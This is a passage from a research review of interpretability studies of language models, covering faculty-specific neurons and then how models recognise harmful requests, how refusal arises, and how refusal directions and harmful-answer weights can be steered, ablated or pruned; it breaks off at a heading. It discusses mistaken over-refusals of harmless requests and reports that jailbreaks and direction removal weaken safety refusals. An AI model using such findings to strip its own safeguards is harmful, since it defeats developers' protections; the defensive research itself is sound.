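Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the same division in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote or adapted 46 tasks for four faculties. Each task consists of matched pairs of questions with different answers.

| Faculty | Tasks | Example | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
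| Language | 8 | The keys on the table (are) | The key on the table (is) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 86 + 15 = | 86 + 16 = |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck in the bath (floats) | A heavy iron chain in a pool (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition (joyful) | Ali just lost the competition (sad) |

For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much every MLP neuron contributes to the answer, and kept the top 0.1 per cent. The sets of neurons for two tasks from the same faculty overlap by 12.9 per cent on average, and those for two tasks from different faculties by 3.0 per cent. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so different faculties share some neurons.

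The important neurons for all four faculties lie mainly in the same middle and late layers, so depth does not explain their separation. Those for language also appear in early layers.

Han and colleagues then interfered with one task's top neurons while the model worked on another task. Suppose the neurons come from a logic task and the model is adding 86 and 15. The researchers give these neurons the activity they would have for 86 + 16. If the addition depends on them, the model's answer should move towards 102. They did not test any task on its own neurons, because an effect there would be trivial.

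The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Faculty | Its neurons, its other tasks | Its neurons, other faculties' tasks | Other faculties' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning come close to a clean double dissociation. The last two columns are averages over three faculties, but 20 of the 38 non-language tasks test formal reasoning, so averages of 0.5 and 0.4 make a large effect between language and formal reasoning unlikely. Physical reasoning is less well isolated. For social reasoning, neither difference is statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish a double dissociation for reasoning about other minds.

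Han and colleagues also give a free-text example, in which they asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Disabling language neurons produced errors such as "entangment" but left the physics correct, while disabling physical reasoning neurons produced grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. The example is a single question, and the researchers disabled 5 per cent of the neurons to make the effect visible.

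### Shared vocabulary and other explanations

Tasks within a faculty also share vocabulary, since physical questions mention materials and social ones mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and measured how well the groups matched the four faculties. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best of four similarity measures scored 0.39, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neuron overlap. Similar wording may explain part of the neuron-based grouping, but probably not all of it.

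Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can handle the language tasks but fails the others. The analysis separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They take this as evidence that the separation comes from solving the tasks rather than from their vocabulary. However, GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question, so attribution patching had little to trace. The result shows that the datasets don't produce the pattern in every model, but it is weaker evidence that vocabulary isn't the cause.

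Some tasks within a faculty are close variants of each other. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, and eight of the formal tasks are sums written in digits or words. This similarity raises the overlap within faculties, and it means the language tasks cover only a small part of what a model needs to write a paragraph.

For a developer, the main limitation is that the intervention gives the neurons misleading values instead of disabling them. When the researchers set the neurons to their average activity in one 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy within the same faculty fell by only 2 to 8 points. The effect was still selective, since other faculties lost about 0.6 points, but the model kept most of its ability.

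Disrupting more neurons reduces performance further, including in faculties that weren't targeted. In the same model, disrupting the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent increased the drop in performance from 18 to 43 points in the targeted faculty, and from 2 to 17 points in the others.

### Arithmetic in the hidden state

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, found an even sharper division between language and arithmetic, but their results reveal less about which parts of the model are involved. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to distinguish language from simple sums. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on new texts was 100 per cent after every layer.

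The presence of digits doesn't explain this result, because the language texts included questions with numerical answers, such as the atomic number of hydrogen, and some of the arithmetic problems were written in words ("three times one minus two equals?").

But the classifiers could also perfectly distinguish sums written in digits from sums written in words. Han and colleagues, who studied larger models, found that arithmetic problems in different formats use the same neurons. The perfect separation of language from arithmetic may therefore not reflect different parts of the model either.

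School word problems, which require both reading and arithmetic, fell on the language side of the boundary at every layer and formed their own cluster. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models have many arithmetic regions, one for each format. The classifier may simply have learned to recognise bare equations. The researchers didn't intervene on the hidden states and say a causal test is still needed.

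### Formal and functional language skills

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle are more sceptical about a human-like division between formal and functional skills. Formal skills, such as making a verb agree with its subject, are needed to get the form of language right. Functional skills, such as recalling a fact or tracking who has what, are needed to do something with language.

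The researchers compared five formal and five functional tasks in five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They defined each task's circuit as the smallest set of top-ranked connections that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. If models had a language network like the brain's, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with circuits for functional tasks.

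| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuits for formal tasks overlap only slightly more with one another than with circuits for functional tasks, which gives little support to the idea of a single language network.

Circuits for formal and functional tasks may overlap because functional tasks in English also require formal skills. To test this, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle added two tasks, sums written in digits and repeating random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. The MLP blocks are a more likely source of the overlap, since all of them appear in every circuit, but removing the connections common to all circuits reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

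The last column of the table comes from a transfer test, scored as follows:

transfer = (score with the circuit − score on the corrupted prompt) ÷ (score of the intact model − score on the corrupted prompt)

If the intact model scores +4, the corrupted run scores −4 and the borrowed circuit scores −3, transfer is 1 ÷ 8, or about 0.13. Even a circuit from one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another. But it recovers still less on tasks of the other kind, and when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The division was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from individual entries in the components' outputs.

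### Theory of mind and pragmatics

None of these ten tasks involves reasoning about other minds. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same parts for theory of mind and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker intends from context, as with irony). Their specialisation hypothesis is that the parts differ, and the alternative, integration, is that they are largely the same. Brain research suggests integration in humans.

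Across 48 models, those that did better on theory of mind also did better on pragmatics (a correlation of 0.68). More capable models might be better at both, so the researchers ran ablations in 20 of the models.

The researchers adapted the functional localizer from neuroscience. In one target story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look first. A control story involves outdated information but no belief, such as a bus timetable printed before a change. The researchers zeroed the hidden-state entries whose activity differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1 per cent of all entries. As a comparison, they zeroed the same number of entries whose activity differed least.

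Disabling the theory-of-mind entries impaired both theory of mind and pragmatics more than disabling the comparison entries did. This favours integration, but the extra harm was small. Relative to the intact model, the estimated effects were 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatics (in the units of the statistical model), but relative to the model with the comparison entries disabled, they were only 0.06 and 0.07. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from disabling that many entries, whichever they are. Only three of the eight versions of the localizer clearly or marginally showed the extra harm.

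The evidence that these entries are specific to social reasoning is also weak. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that the ablation would have a larger effect on pragmatics than on two general language benchmarks, and the data didn't support this. Accuracy on those benchmarks didn't fall reliably either, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a similar loss. For most versions of the localizer, the ablation had its largest effect on tracking which object is in which box, a task that requires no theory of mind.

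Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested localizers on 16 models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They found that disabling the selected units reduced performance no more than disabling random ones. Disabling units selected for arithmetic even impaired theory of mind more than disabling units selected for theory of mind. They used only ten stories of each kind, while Tsvilodub and colleagues generated 100 for each condition, which may partly explain the different results.

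A localizer can also select units that differ greatly in activity but have little effect on the answer. Some entries in the hidden state are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle point out that localizers tend to select these entries, and that setting them to zero can damage the whole model. For theory of mind, the differences in activity can themselves be small. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports a selectivity of 1.39 for language units, 0.54 for arithmetic units and 0.15 for theory-of-mind units.

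### Where the studies disagree

The two main studies of circuits use similar language tasks, and Han and colleagues took two of theirs from the other paper. The studies differ more in other ways, so the choice of language tasks is unlikely to explain their different conclusions.

| | Han and colleagues | Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Neurons inside MLP blocks | Mainly connections between components |
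| Cut-off | Top 0.1% | Enough to recover 85% of performance |
| Models | 24 to 123 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 2 to 8 billion parameters, base |
| Other tasks | Three separate kinds of reasoning | One broad functional group |
| Criterion | More overlap within a faculty than between faculties | High overlap among formal tasks |

Much of the disagreement is about how much overlap counts as evidence of a single language network. In the first study, two language tasks overlap by 9.9 per cent on average, so they share about 18 per cent of their top neurons. Han and colleagues count this as modular because language tasks share only about 2 per cent with other tasks. By the other paper's standard, the overlap between language tasks would be too low to show a single language network.

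The cut-off also affects how separate the faculties appear. When Han and colleagues include the top 5 per cent of neurons, overlap within a faculty is only 1.4 times the overlap between faculties (14.1 against 10.2 per cent). The ratio of the medians in the other study is also about 1.4 (0.15 against 0.11). This match may be a coincidence, because the studies examine different parts of the model and use different tasks, but it suggests that they would disagree less if they used similar cut-offs.

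Larger models may also be more specialised, although separation didn't increase steadily with size in the range that Han and colleagues studied. Nobody has run both analyses on the same models.

The results agree better on what the parts do. Transfer works better within the formal and functional groups than between them, and interfering with a task's neurons does the most harm to tasks in the same faculty. Tsvilodub and colleagues' result is also consistent with this, because theory of mind and pragmatics both involve working out what someone is thinking. It would conflict with Han and colleagues' account only if social reasoning shared as much with grammar as with pragmatics, and the evidence on that is inconclusive.

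### Topics within one faculty

A separation between grammar and arithmetic doesn't imply one between warnings and sales pitches, which both need grammar and some idea of what the reader knows or wants. Han and colleagues' ablations give a reason to expect interference between the two, since tasks within a faculty depended on one another's neurons much more than tasks from different faculties did.

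This doesn't rule out separate neurons for the two kinds of text. The top neurons for pairs of social reasoning tasks overlap by only 8.6 per cent on average. But Han and colleagues didn't compare repeated searches for the same task, so we can't tell how much of the difference reflects the tasks themselves.

Warnings and sales pitches may also rely on the same abilities to different degrees. A warning that a heater can set curtains alight requires more physical reasoning than a promise of a cosy evening. A developer who disabled neurons for physical reasoning might therefore harm the warning more. But this would weaken the model's physical reasoning rather than its tendency to warn, so it could also harm an explanation of how the heater works or advice on treating a burn.

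## Harmful requests: where they are recognised and where refusal arises

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. To refuse for the right reason, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful and then write a refusal. Either step can happen without the other. Models sometimes answer harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room.

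The evidence favours separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which matters to developers who want fewer mistaken refusals. Different kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with fraud and declining to answer an unanswerable question, also have partly different directions, but changing one often changes the others.

### The safety layers of 2024

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, claimed that a short run of layers in the middle of the network is crucial for recognising malicious questions. They put ordinary and malicious questions into the same template, so that every prompt ended in the same token, and followed that token's hidden state through four small chat models. At each layer they calculated:

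gap = average angle between an ordinary and a malicious question − average angle between two ordinary questions

The gap was almost zero in the first few layers, widened in the middle and then levelled off. Three of the models had published versions from before safety training, and those showed no gap. The researchers concluded that safety training creates the safety layers. When they strengthened layers 7 to 12 of Llama 3 8B by 20 per cent, the number of malicious questions the model was inclined to answer fell from 29 to 9. Freezing the safety layers during later training helped preserve refusals, while freezing other layers did not.

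Models without safety training may still encode information about harm even though they show no gap, because two hidden states can differ along one direction and still be nearly parallel overall. The experiment also can't separate recognition of harm from refusal, because most of the malicious questions were both harmful and refused.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the models' mistakes to separate the two. In three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they looked at harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused. They read the hidden state at two tokens. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the fixed text that chat software adds after a request to show that it is the model's turn. Both tokens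 come after the whole request, so both can carry information about all of it. Each hidden state got a score:

score = similarity to the average refused harmful request − similarity to the average accepted harmless request

At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests scored as harmful and refused harmless requests scored as harmless. At the end of the added text, both scored according to whether the model accepted or refused them, so accepted harmful requests looked like accepted harmless ones. Some of the refused harmless requests came from a dataset of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Their harmless scores at the end of the request make it less likely that the signal there only reflects alarming words.

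Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first token and a refusal direction at the second. To test what the directions do, they took harmless requests and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". They tended to switch to an affirmative answer such as "Certainly" when the harmfulness direction was added, but still tended to say "No" when the refusal direction was added. This is good evidence that the directions have different roles, because both should have produced "No" if they only triggered refusals.

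Recognition and refusal are connected, since adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary request also makes the models refuse. But a model can still recognise a request as harmful when it fails to refuse it. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. A detector built on the harmfulness signal did about as well as a dedicated safety classifier, or better, so this signal may be more useful for monitoring than the refusal signal.

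### A small signal in the middle and a large one at the end

Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied how the two signals develop over the 19 layers of Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, they used 100 malicious prompts, each paired with a matching harmless prompt, in six languages.

Refused and answered requests were furthest apart along the harm direction at layer 9, where they differed by 0.95 standard deviations. If both groups are normally distributed, a random refused request would score higher than a random answered one about 75 per cent of the time. The change in the hidden state that accompanied refusal was much larger and came later, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, the last layer. It was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every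 layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

These lengths may exaggerate how late refusal arises, because hidden states tend to grow with depth and those in this model's last layer are unusually large. Kompella and Mahajan also measured the harm direction at the end of the prompt but the refusal direction later, where the model gives its verdict after its written reasoning.

Steering suggests that refusal is determined well before the last layers. Adding the harm direction at layers 5 to 10 made the model refuse many more harmful requests, but the effect fell sharply after layers 11 and 12. Adding the direction again for every new token produced refusals. When the researchers added it in a single pass through the network, the model became more likely to refuse for a few layers, but the effect had vanished by the output.

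The comparison between languages also supports a distinction between recognition and refusal. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, yet the model refused harmful requests less reliably in the Indian languages. The harm signal was weaker in those languages, so poorer recognition may still explain part of the difference in refusal.

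### Evidence against one safety depth

Even for recognising harmful requests, the most important layer depends on the language and perhaps on the kind of harm. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) made each layer's output 20 per cent stronger or weaker and counted how many harmful requests the model refused. In Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 had a large influence in many of the 18 languages they tested. But influence also peaked at layers 12 to 14 for Japanese and Korean, and it peaked at layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. In all four models tested, the second and third most influential layers had a substantial fraction of the influence of the first.

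The same researchers measured how strongly SAE features for harm responded to four categories of harmful request at four layers of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Layer | Pattern of activity |
|---|---|
| 3 | Weak and similar for all four categories |
| 7 | Strong for drugs and phishing |
| 11 | Strongest for phishing, and higher for disinformation |
| 15 | Strong for malware, drugs and phishing |

This suggests that different harms become visible at different depths, but it doesn't show exactly where each one peaks. The study sampled only four of the model's 32 layers, and each layer needs its own SAE, so activity at one layer isn't directly comparable with activity at another. The activity of a feature also doesn't show that the model relies on it.

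A practical test gives better support for using several layers. It compared filters that remove training examples likely to weaken a model's refusals. In three of four models, a filter that used several layers led to fewer harmful answers than the best single-layer filter. In the fourth, the two were about equal.

The refusal mechanism also appears to be redundant in Llama 3.1 8B, since no single layer seems to be necessary for refusal. A layer can therefore be a good place to read or strengthen the refusal signal without being the place where refusal happens.

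In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied at what depth system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, change a model's hidden states. They gave 17 models the same 100 questions with and without each of 20 system prompts. They counted a layer as changed if the similarity between its hidden states in the two conditions fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages for the 14 smaller models.

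| Type of system prompt | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

Usama and Chang also compared the safety prompts with an instruction that the model has no restrictions. In each model, they correlated how much the two kinds of prompt changed each layer, and the average correlation was 0.997. They conclude that restrictive and permissive instructions engage identical pathways.

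The data don't support such a strong conclusion. The correlation compares how much each layer changes, not in which direction, so two instructions could push the same layers in opposite directions. Within statistical uncertainty, safety prompts also changed no more layers than minimal ones did, so the common profile may come from adding any short instruction. The 100 questions covered facts, reasoning and creative writing rather than harmful requests, so a safety instruction was barely relevant to them. The experiment does show that depth alone doesn't distinguish the two instructions. A classifier could identify the type of system prompt at every layer, usually with almost no errors, which is another case where information can be decoded even though little else changes.

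### From particular harms to refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, features for particular kinds of harm feed a later, general feature for harmful requests, which in turn promotes refusal. Features for fraud and dangerous chemicals, for example, could both lead to refusal through this general feature. Changing the general feature would then affect all kinds of harmful request, whereas changing the fraud feature would affect only one.

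The account comes from attribution graphs. The researchers replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one influenced the others and the output. Because the replacement is imperfect, the graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by suppressing features in the original model. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are successes, so the model may use this route in some cases but not usually.

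Zhao and colleagues' results fit this route. Their harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while their refusal directions were more alike.

Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain how attention heads pick out harmful content. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, concentrated on the heads. He studied both safety refusals and political censorship, and worked out the mechanism in most detail for politically sensitive prompts in Qwen3 8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

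1. By layers 15 and 16, the hidden state reflects whether the prompt is politically sensitive in context.
2. A head in layer 17, which he calls the gate, attends to the sensitive words and adds a signal to the hidden state.
3. Heads in layers 22 and 23, the amplifiers, strengthen the signal towards refusal. They attend to formatting rather than to the sensitive words.
4. Other heads and the MLP blocks carry most of the signal that reaches the output.

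Frank calls the gate a trigger because its direct contribution to the output is tiny. When he disabled it, the contributions of five of six amplifier heads fell by 5 to 26 per cent. But swapping the gate's activity between a sensitive prompt and a matched control changed the overall signal by only about 1 per cent. This effect is larger than chance would produce, but small enough that detection could also lead to refusal through many other routes.

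Frank found a candidate for the gate in each of nine models from six companies, but confirmed its effect on amplifiers in only three. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, the candidate is in or next to the last layer, which leaves almost no room for amplifiers after it. The Llama candidate was in layer 13 when he used 16 pairs of prompts and in layer 27 when he used 120, so it calls for the same caution as other circuits that change with the sample of prompts.

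The route from detection to refusal also depends on the topic. Qwen3 8B consistently refused prompts on only one of 15 political topics, the Tiananmen Square protests. On most others, it gave a factual, evasive or slanted answer. When Frank strengthened the detection signal to the highest setting, the model refused six of eight prompts on internal Communist Party politics and five of eight on Xi Jinping and the party's rule. It never refused prompts about Hong Kong and gave slanted answers instead.

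These thresholds come from eight prompts per topic, and they concern political topics rather than kinds of harm. If harms behave the same way, a single caution setting for a model would be too strict for some topics and too lax for others. A threshold may also be too simple a description, because one prompt with a detection score of 8.19 got a factual answer, while another with a score of 7.76 got a refusal.

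### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that fall into four groups:

| Reason for refusing | Sets of prompts |
|---|---|
| Safety or policy | Two general safety sets, hate speech, help with crime, inappropriate topics, professional advice |
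| The model lacks the ability | Unsupported tasks, requests that treat the model as a person |
| The request is unclear | Incomplete questions, questions with no determinate answer |
| No good reason | Harmless requests that sound harmful |

The direction for each set was the average hidden state over at least 32 prompts that should lead to a refusal, or that tend to cause a mistaken one, minus the average over an equal number of benign prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for missing abilities or unclear requests.

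The researchers then added each of the 11 directions to the hidden state while the model worked on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Without steering, the model refused half of each group. For every direction, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together as the researchers increased the strength. Four directions for missing abilities and unclear requests took effect slightly more gradually, but showed the same trade-off.

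At the highest strengths the model refused nearly everything, which would hide any difference between the directions. The shared trade-off is more informative because it also appears at lower strengths.

The form of the refusal did differ with the direction. The model cited a policy, said that information was missing, or deflected the question. An analysis with SAEs found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, along with features specific to a style or subject.

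### How different directions can have the same effect

Suppose each refusal direction is the sum of a common part and a part of its own:

direction = a × common part + b × specific part, with a² + b² = 1

Suppose also that the specific parts are perpendicular to the common part and to one another. The cosine similarity between any two directions is then a². If that similarity is 0.5, *a* is about 0.71, so adding any of the directions with a strength of 10 moves the hidden state by about 7.1 along the common part. If the model refuses whenever the common part exceeds a threshold, all the directions will produce refusals at about the same strength, though the specific parts can still affect the wording.

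The directions could also have the same effect on refusal without sharing any component. For example, later layers might produce a refusal when *x* + *y* exceeds 5, where *x* measures danger and *y* measures missing information. Adding the same amount to either would then have the same effect, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Equal effects under steering therefore don't prove that refusals share a direction.

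The cosines may also overstate how much the directions share, because Joad and colleagues used the same pool of benign prompts for 10 of the 11 directions. If the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the benign pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the benign average then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. So a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 could arise just because both directions are measured from the same benign prompts. A fairer comparison would give each kind of refusal its own matched controls.

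### Not knowing and not being allowed

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses two kinds of refusal. Its prompts come in groups of four that share a topic and a form. One template asks how to find a phone number. If the number belongs to a fictional person, the model should say that it can't know. If it is a real person's private number, the model should decline for privacy reasons. Each of these prompts has a control with almost the same wording that the model can properly answer.

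The final set contains 213 groups on which all six models behaved as intended, so it consists of clear cases. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three were standard chat models, and three had extra training in both kinds of refusal.

The knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. This is better evidence of a shared direction than the comparison of 11 kinds, because each kind of refusal has its own controls and the similarity is well above 0.5.

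Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a remainder, and report that the common part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. But these numbers follow directly from the cosine:

length of the common part = √((1 + cosine) ÷ 2)

By this method, two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.79 have a common part of √(1.79 ÷ 2), or about 0.95. Even two perpendicular directions would have a common part of 0.71. The split is calculated from the cosine similarity alone, so it adds no further evidence.

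The transfer test gave lopsided results. The researchers trained probes to distinguish one kind of refusal from its controls, then tested them on both kinds, where chance accuracy was 50%.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on knowledge refusals | Accuracy on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Safety refusals | 81–86% | 82–86% |

Son and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the safety direction captures more of what the two kinds have in common. Alternatively, the knowledge probe may have learned a narrower cue. Many of its prompts mention something that doesn't exist, so a probe that detects unfamiliar names would do very well on them and badly on safety refusals.

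They also found that the differences between knowledge and safety refusals emerge mainly in the upper layers, where knowledge refusals align with uncertainty and safety refusals with policy. They describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later. This seems to conflict with Lindsey and colleagues' account, in which specific harms come first and the general signal later, but both could be right if the model first detects what is wrong with a request, then moves towards refusal, and finally specifies the grounds. Nobody has traced all three stages in one model.

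### Harm and self-reference

Similar directions don't show whether a developer can change one kind of refusal without changing the other. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) tested this in Gemma 2 9B with harmful requests and with self-reference prompts, such as questions about the model's hidden instructions. The directions for the two kinds of prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.25.

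The researchers weakened each kind of refusal largely without affecting the other. One intervention cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent, while refusals of self-reference prompts stayed at 100 per cent. Another cut refusals of self-reference prompts from 100 to 35 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95 per cent.

This apparent double dissociation rests on 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, and its second half is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The measure counted any reply containing typical refusal phrases as a refusal. When a language model judged the same outputs, formal refusals of self-reference prompts fell from 65 to 40 per cent, while vaguer deflections rose from 35 to 50 per cent. The tested model still mostly withheld the information, but more often by deflecting.

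Khindkar and Povarova consider whether each kind of refusal might have its own circuit, or whether two separate detectors might feed a shared mechanism that produces refusals. They favour separate circuits because the two directions take effect at different depths. But when they intervened late in the network to weaken refusals of harmful requests, the model also became more forthcoming on self-reference prompts. A shared mechanism at the end would explain this overlap, and separate detectors before it would explain the selective effects earlier in the network. The experiment used too few prompts to distinguish between the two explanations.

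The clearest result is that adding the harm direction to self-reference prompts raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of the time, but it spoke of preventing harm instead of describing itself as an AI. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect, raising the frequency of phrases about being a language model from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens in refusals of harmful requests.

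Activating features for one kind of refusal while the model answered harmless questions also changed the style of its responses. With harm features, the model refused 8 of 50 questions, and in one case called learning a language potentially dangerous. With self-reference features, it refused 7 of 50 and said that, as a language model, it couldn't learn or experience things. Random features produced no refusals.

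Some outputs changed from a refusal into a warning about the substance in the request. This suggests that a model can still warn about a danger after it stops refusing in the usual way, so a developer who wants to preserve warnings should measure them as well as refusals. But this observation is based on only a handful of outputs, and it doesn't show that separate components of the model produce warnings.

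### What a developer could adjust

A developer who wants a model to refuse more harmful requests would probably do better to strengthen the signal for harm than the signal for refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction throughout the reply, Sarvam-30B refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but 4 per cent of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13 per cent of cases. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, refusals of harmless prompts rose along with refusals of harmful ones.

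The harm direction may be more selective because harmful requests already have part of the signal, so adding a little more is enough to turn an answer into a refusal. However, the comparison is indirect because the two teams used different models and steering strengths. The model had also already wrongly refused half of the benign prompts in Joad and colleagues' test.

Kompella and Mahajan also found a part of the last layer's attention that works against refusal. Halving its output made the model refuse 54 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only one of 35 harmless ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9 per cent. When they doubled the output of the block that promotes refusal, perplexity more than doubled and the replies were garbled. In a second model, the corresponding changes had a weaker effect on refusals.

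It is harder to make a model less cautious in only one respect. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, mistaken refusals of benign prompts nearly disappeared, but so did most safety refusals. The model still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were unclear or beyond its abilities, so a developer could reduce safety refusals and keep some of the other kinds. Removing only the mistaken refusals would require a way to tell them from the justified ones.

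Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests still look harmless in the model's harm signal at the end of the request. A developer might be able to use that signal to decide which refusals to reconsider, without changing the refusal direction for every prompt.

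## Harmful answers: whether the weights behind them can be removed alone

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, it still has to write the harmful answer. If it wrote such answers with weights that are not needed for anything else, a developer could remove them, and a failed refusal would matter less.

One study removed at most a hundred-thousandth of a model's weights and prevented most harmful answers, with little loss of general ability. The removal is less selective than it appears from benchmark scores, because the altered models also tend to refuse when someone asks why a request is dangerous. Another study looked for directions that serve only safety and found none. The two results are compatible because they concern different behaviours and different units (weights and directions).

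### How the weights are chosen

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, worked mainly with three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and the versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They disabled each model's refusals, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and gave every weight a score:

score = weight × gradient of the loss

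The loss is higher when the model assigns the harmful answer a lower probability. A weight's score is its value times its gradient, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02 scores −0.01. Setting that weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.01, making the harmful answer slightly less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

Many of these weights also matter for ordinary text, so the researchers scored all the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and their answers, this time ignoring the sign, and took the most important ones off the list. They then pruned the weights still on the list, which means setting them to zero. These made up about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 of its 8 billion weights.

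This procedure can show that a model needs some weights to give harmful answers but not to produce other text. It can't show that harmful answers have a complete circuit of their own, and a model that keeps only these weights doesn't work at all. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that harmful answers have such a circuit.

### Harmful answers and general ability

The researchers measured harmfulness with a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal or useless reply and 1 to a specific, fully compliant answer. In their hardest standard test, they disabled the model's refusals and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer.

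| Model | Harmfulness before pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.64 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.66 | 91% |

These are the largest reductions achieved with a loss of no more than 5 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions. The pruned models often produced incoherent or repetitive text in place of harmful answers. At the setting the researchers chose for their other tests, Llama's trivia accuracy fell from 68 to 64 per cent, its average score on six reasoning and language benchmarks fell from 63 to 58 per cent, and its instruction following declined most.

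Pruning does not fully prevent harmful answers. When a prompt included 256 examples of a model complying with harmful requests, pruning reduced Llama's harmfulness score only from 0.43 to 0.24, though pruning still worked well in the Qwen models. Fine-tuning (further training) on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. Pruning therefore seems to disrupt the writing of harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them.

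### Explanations and advice

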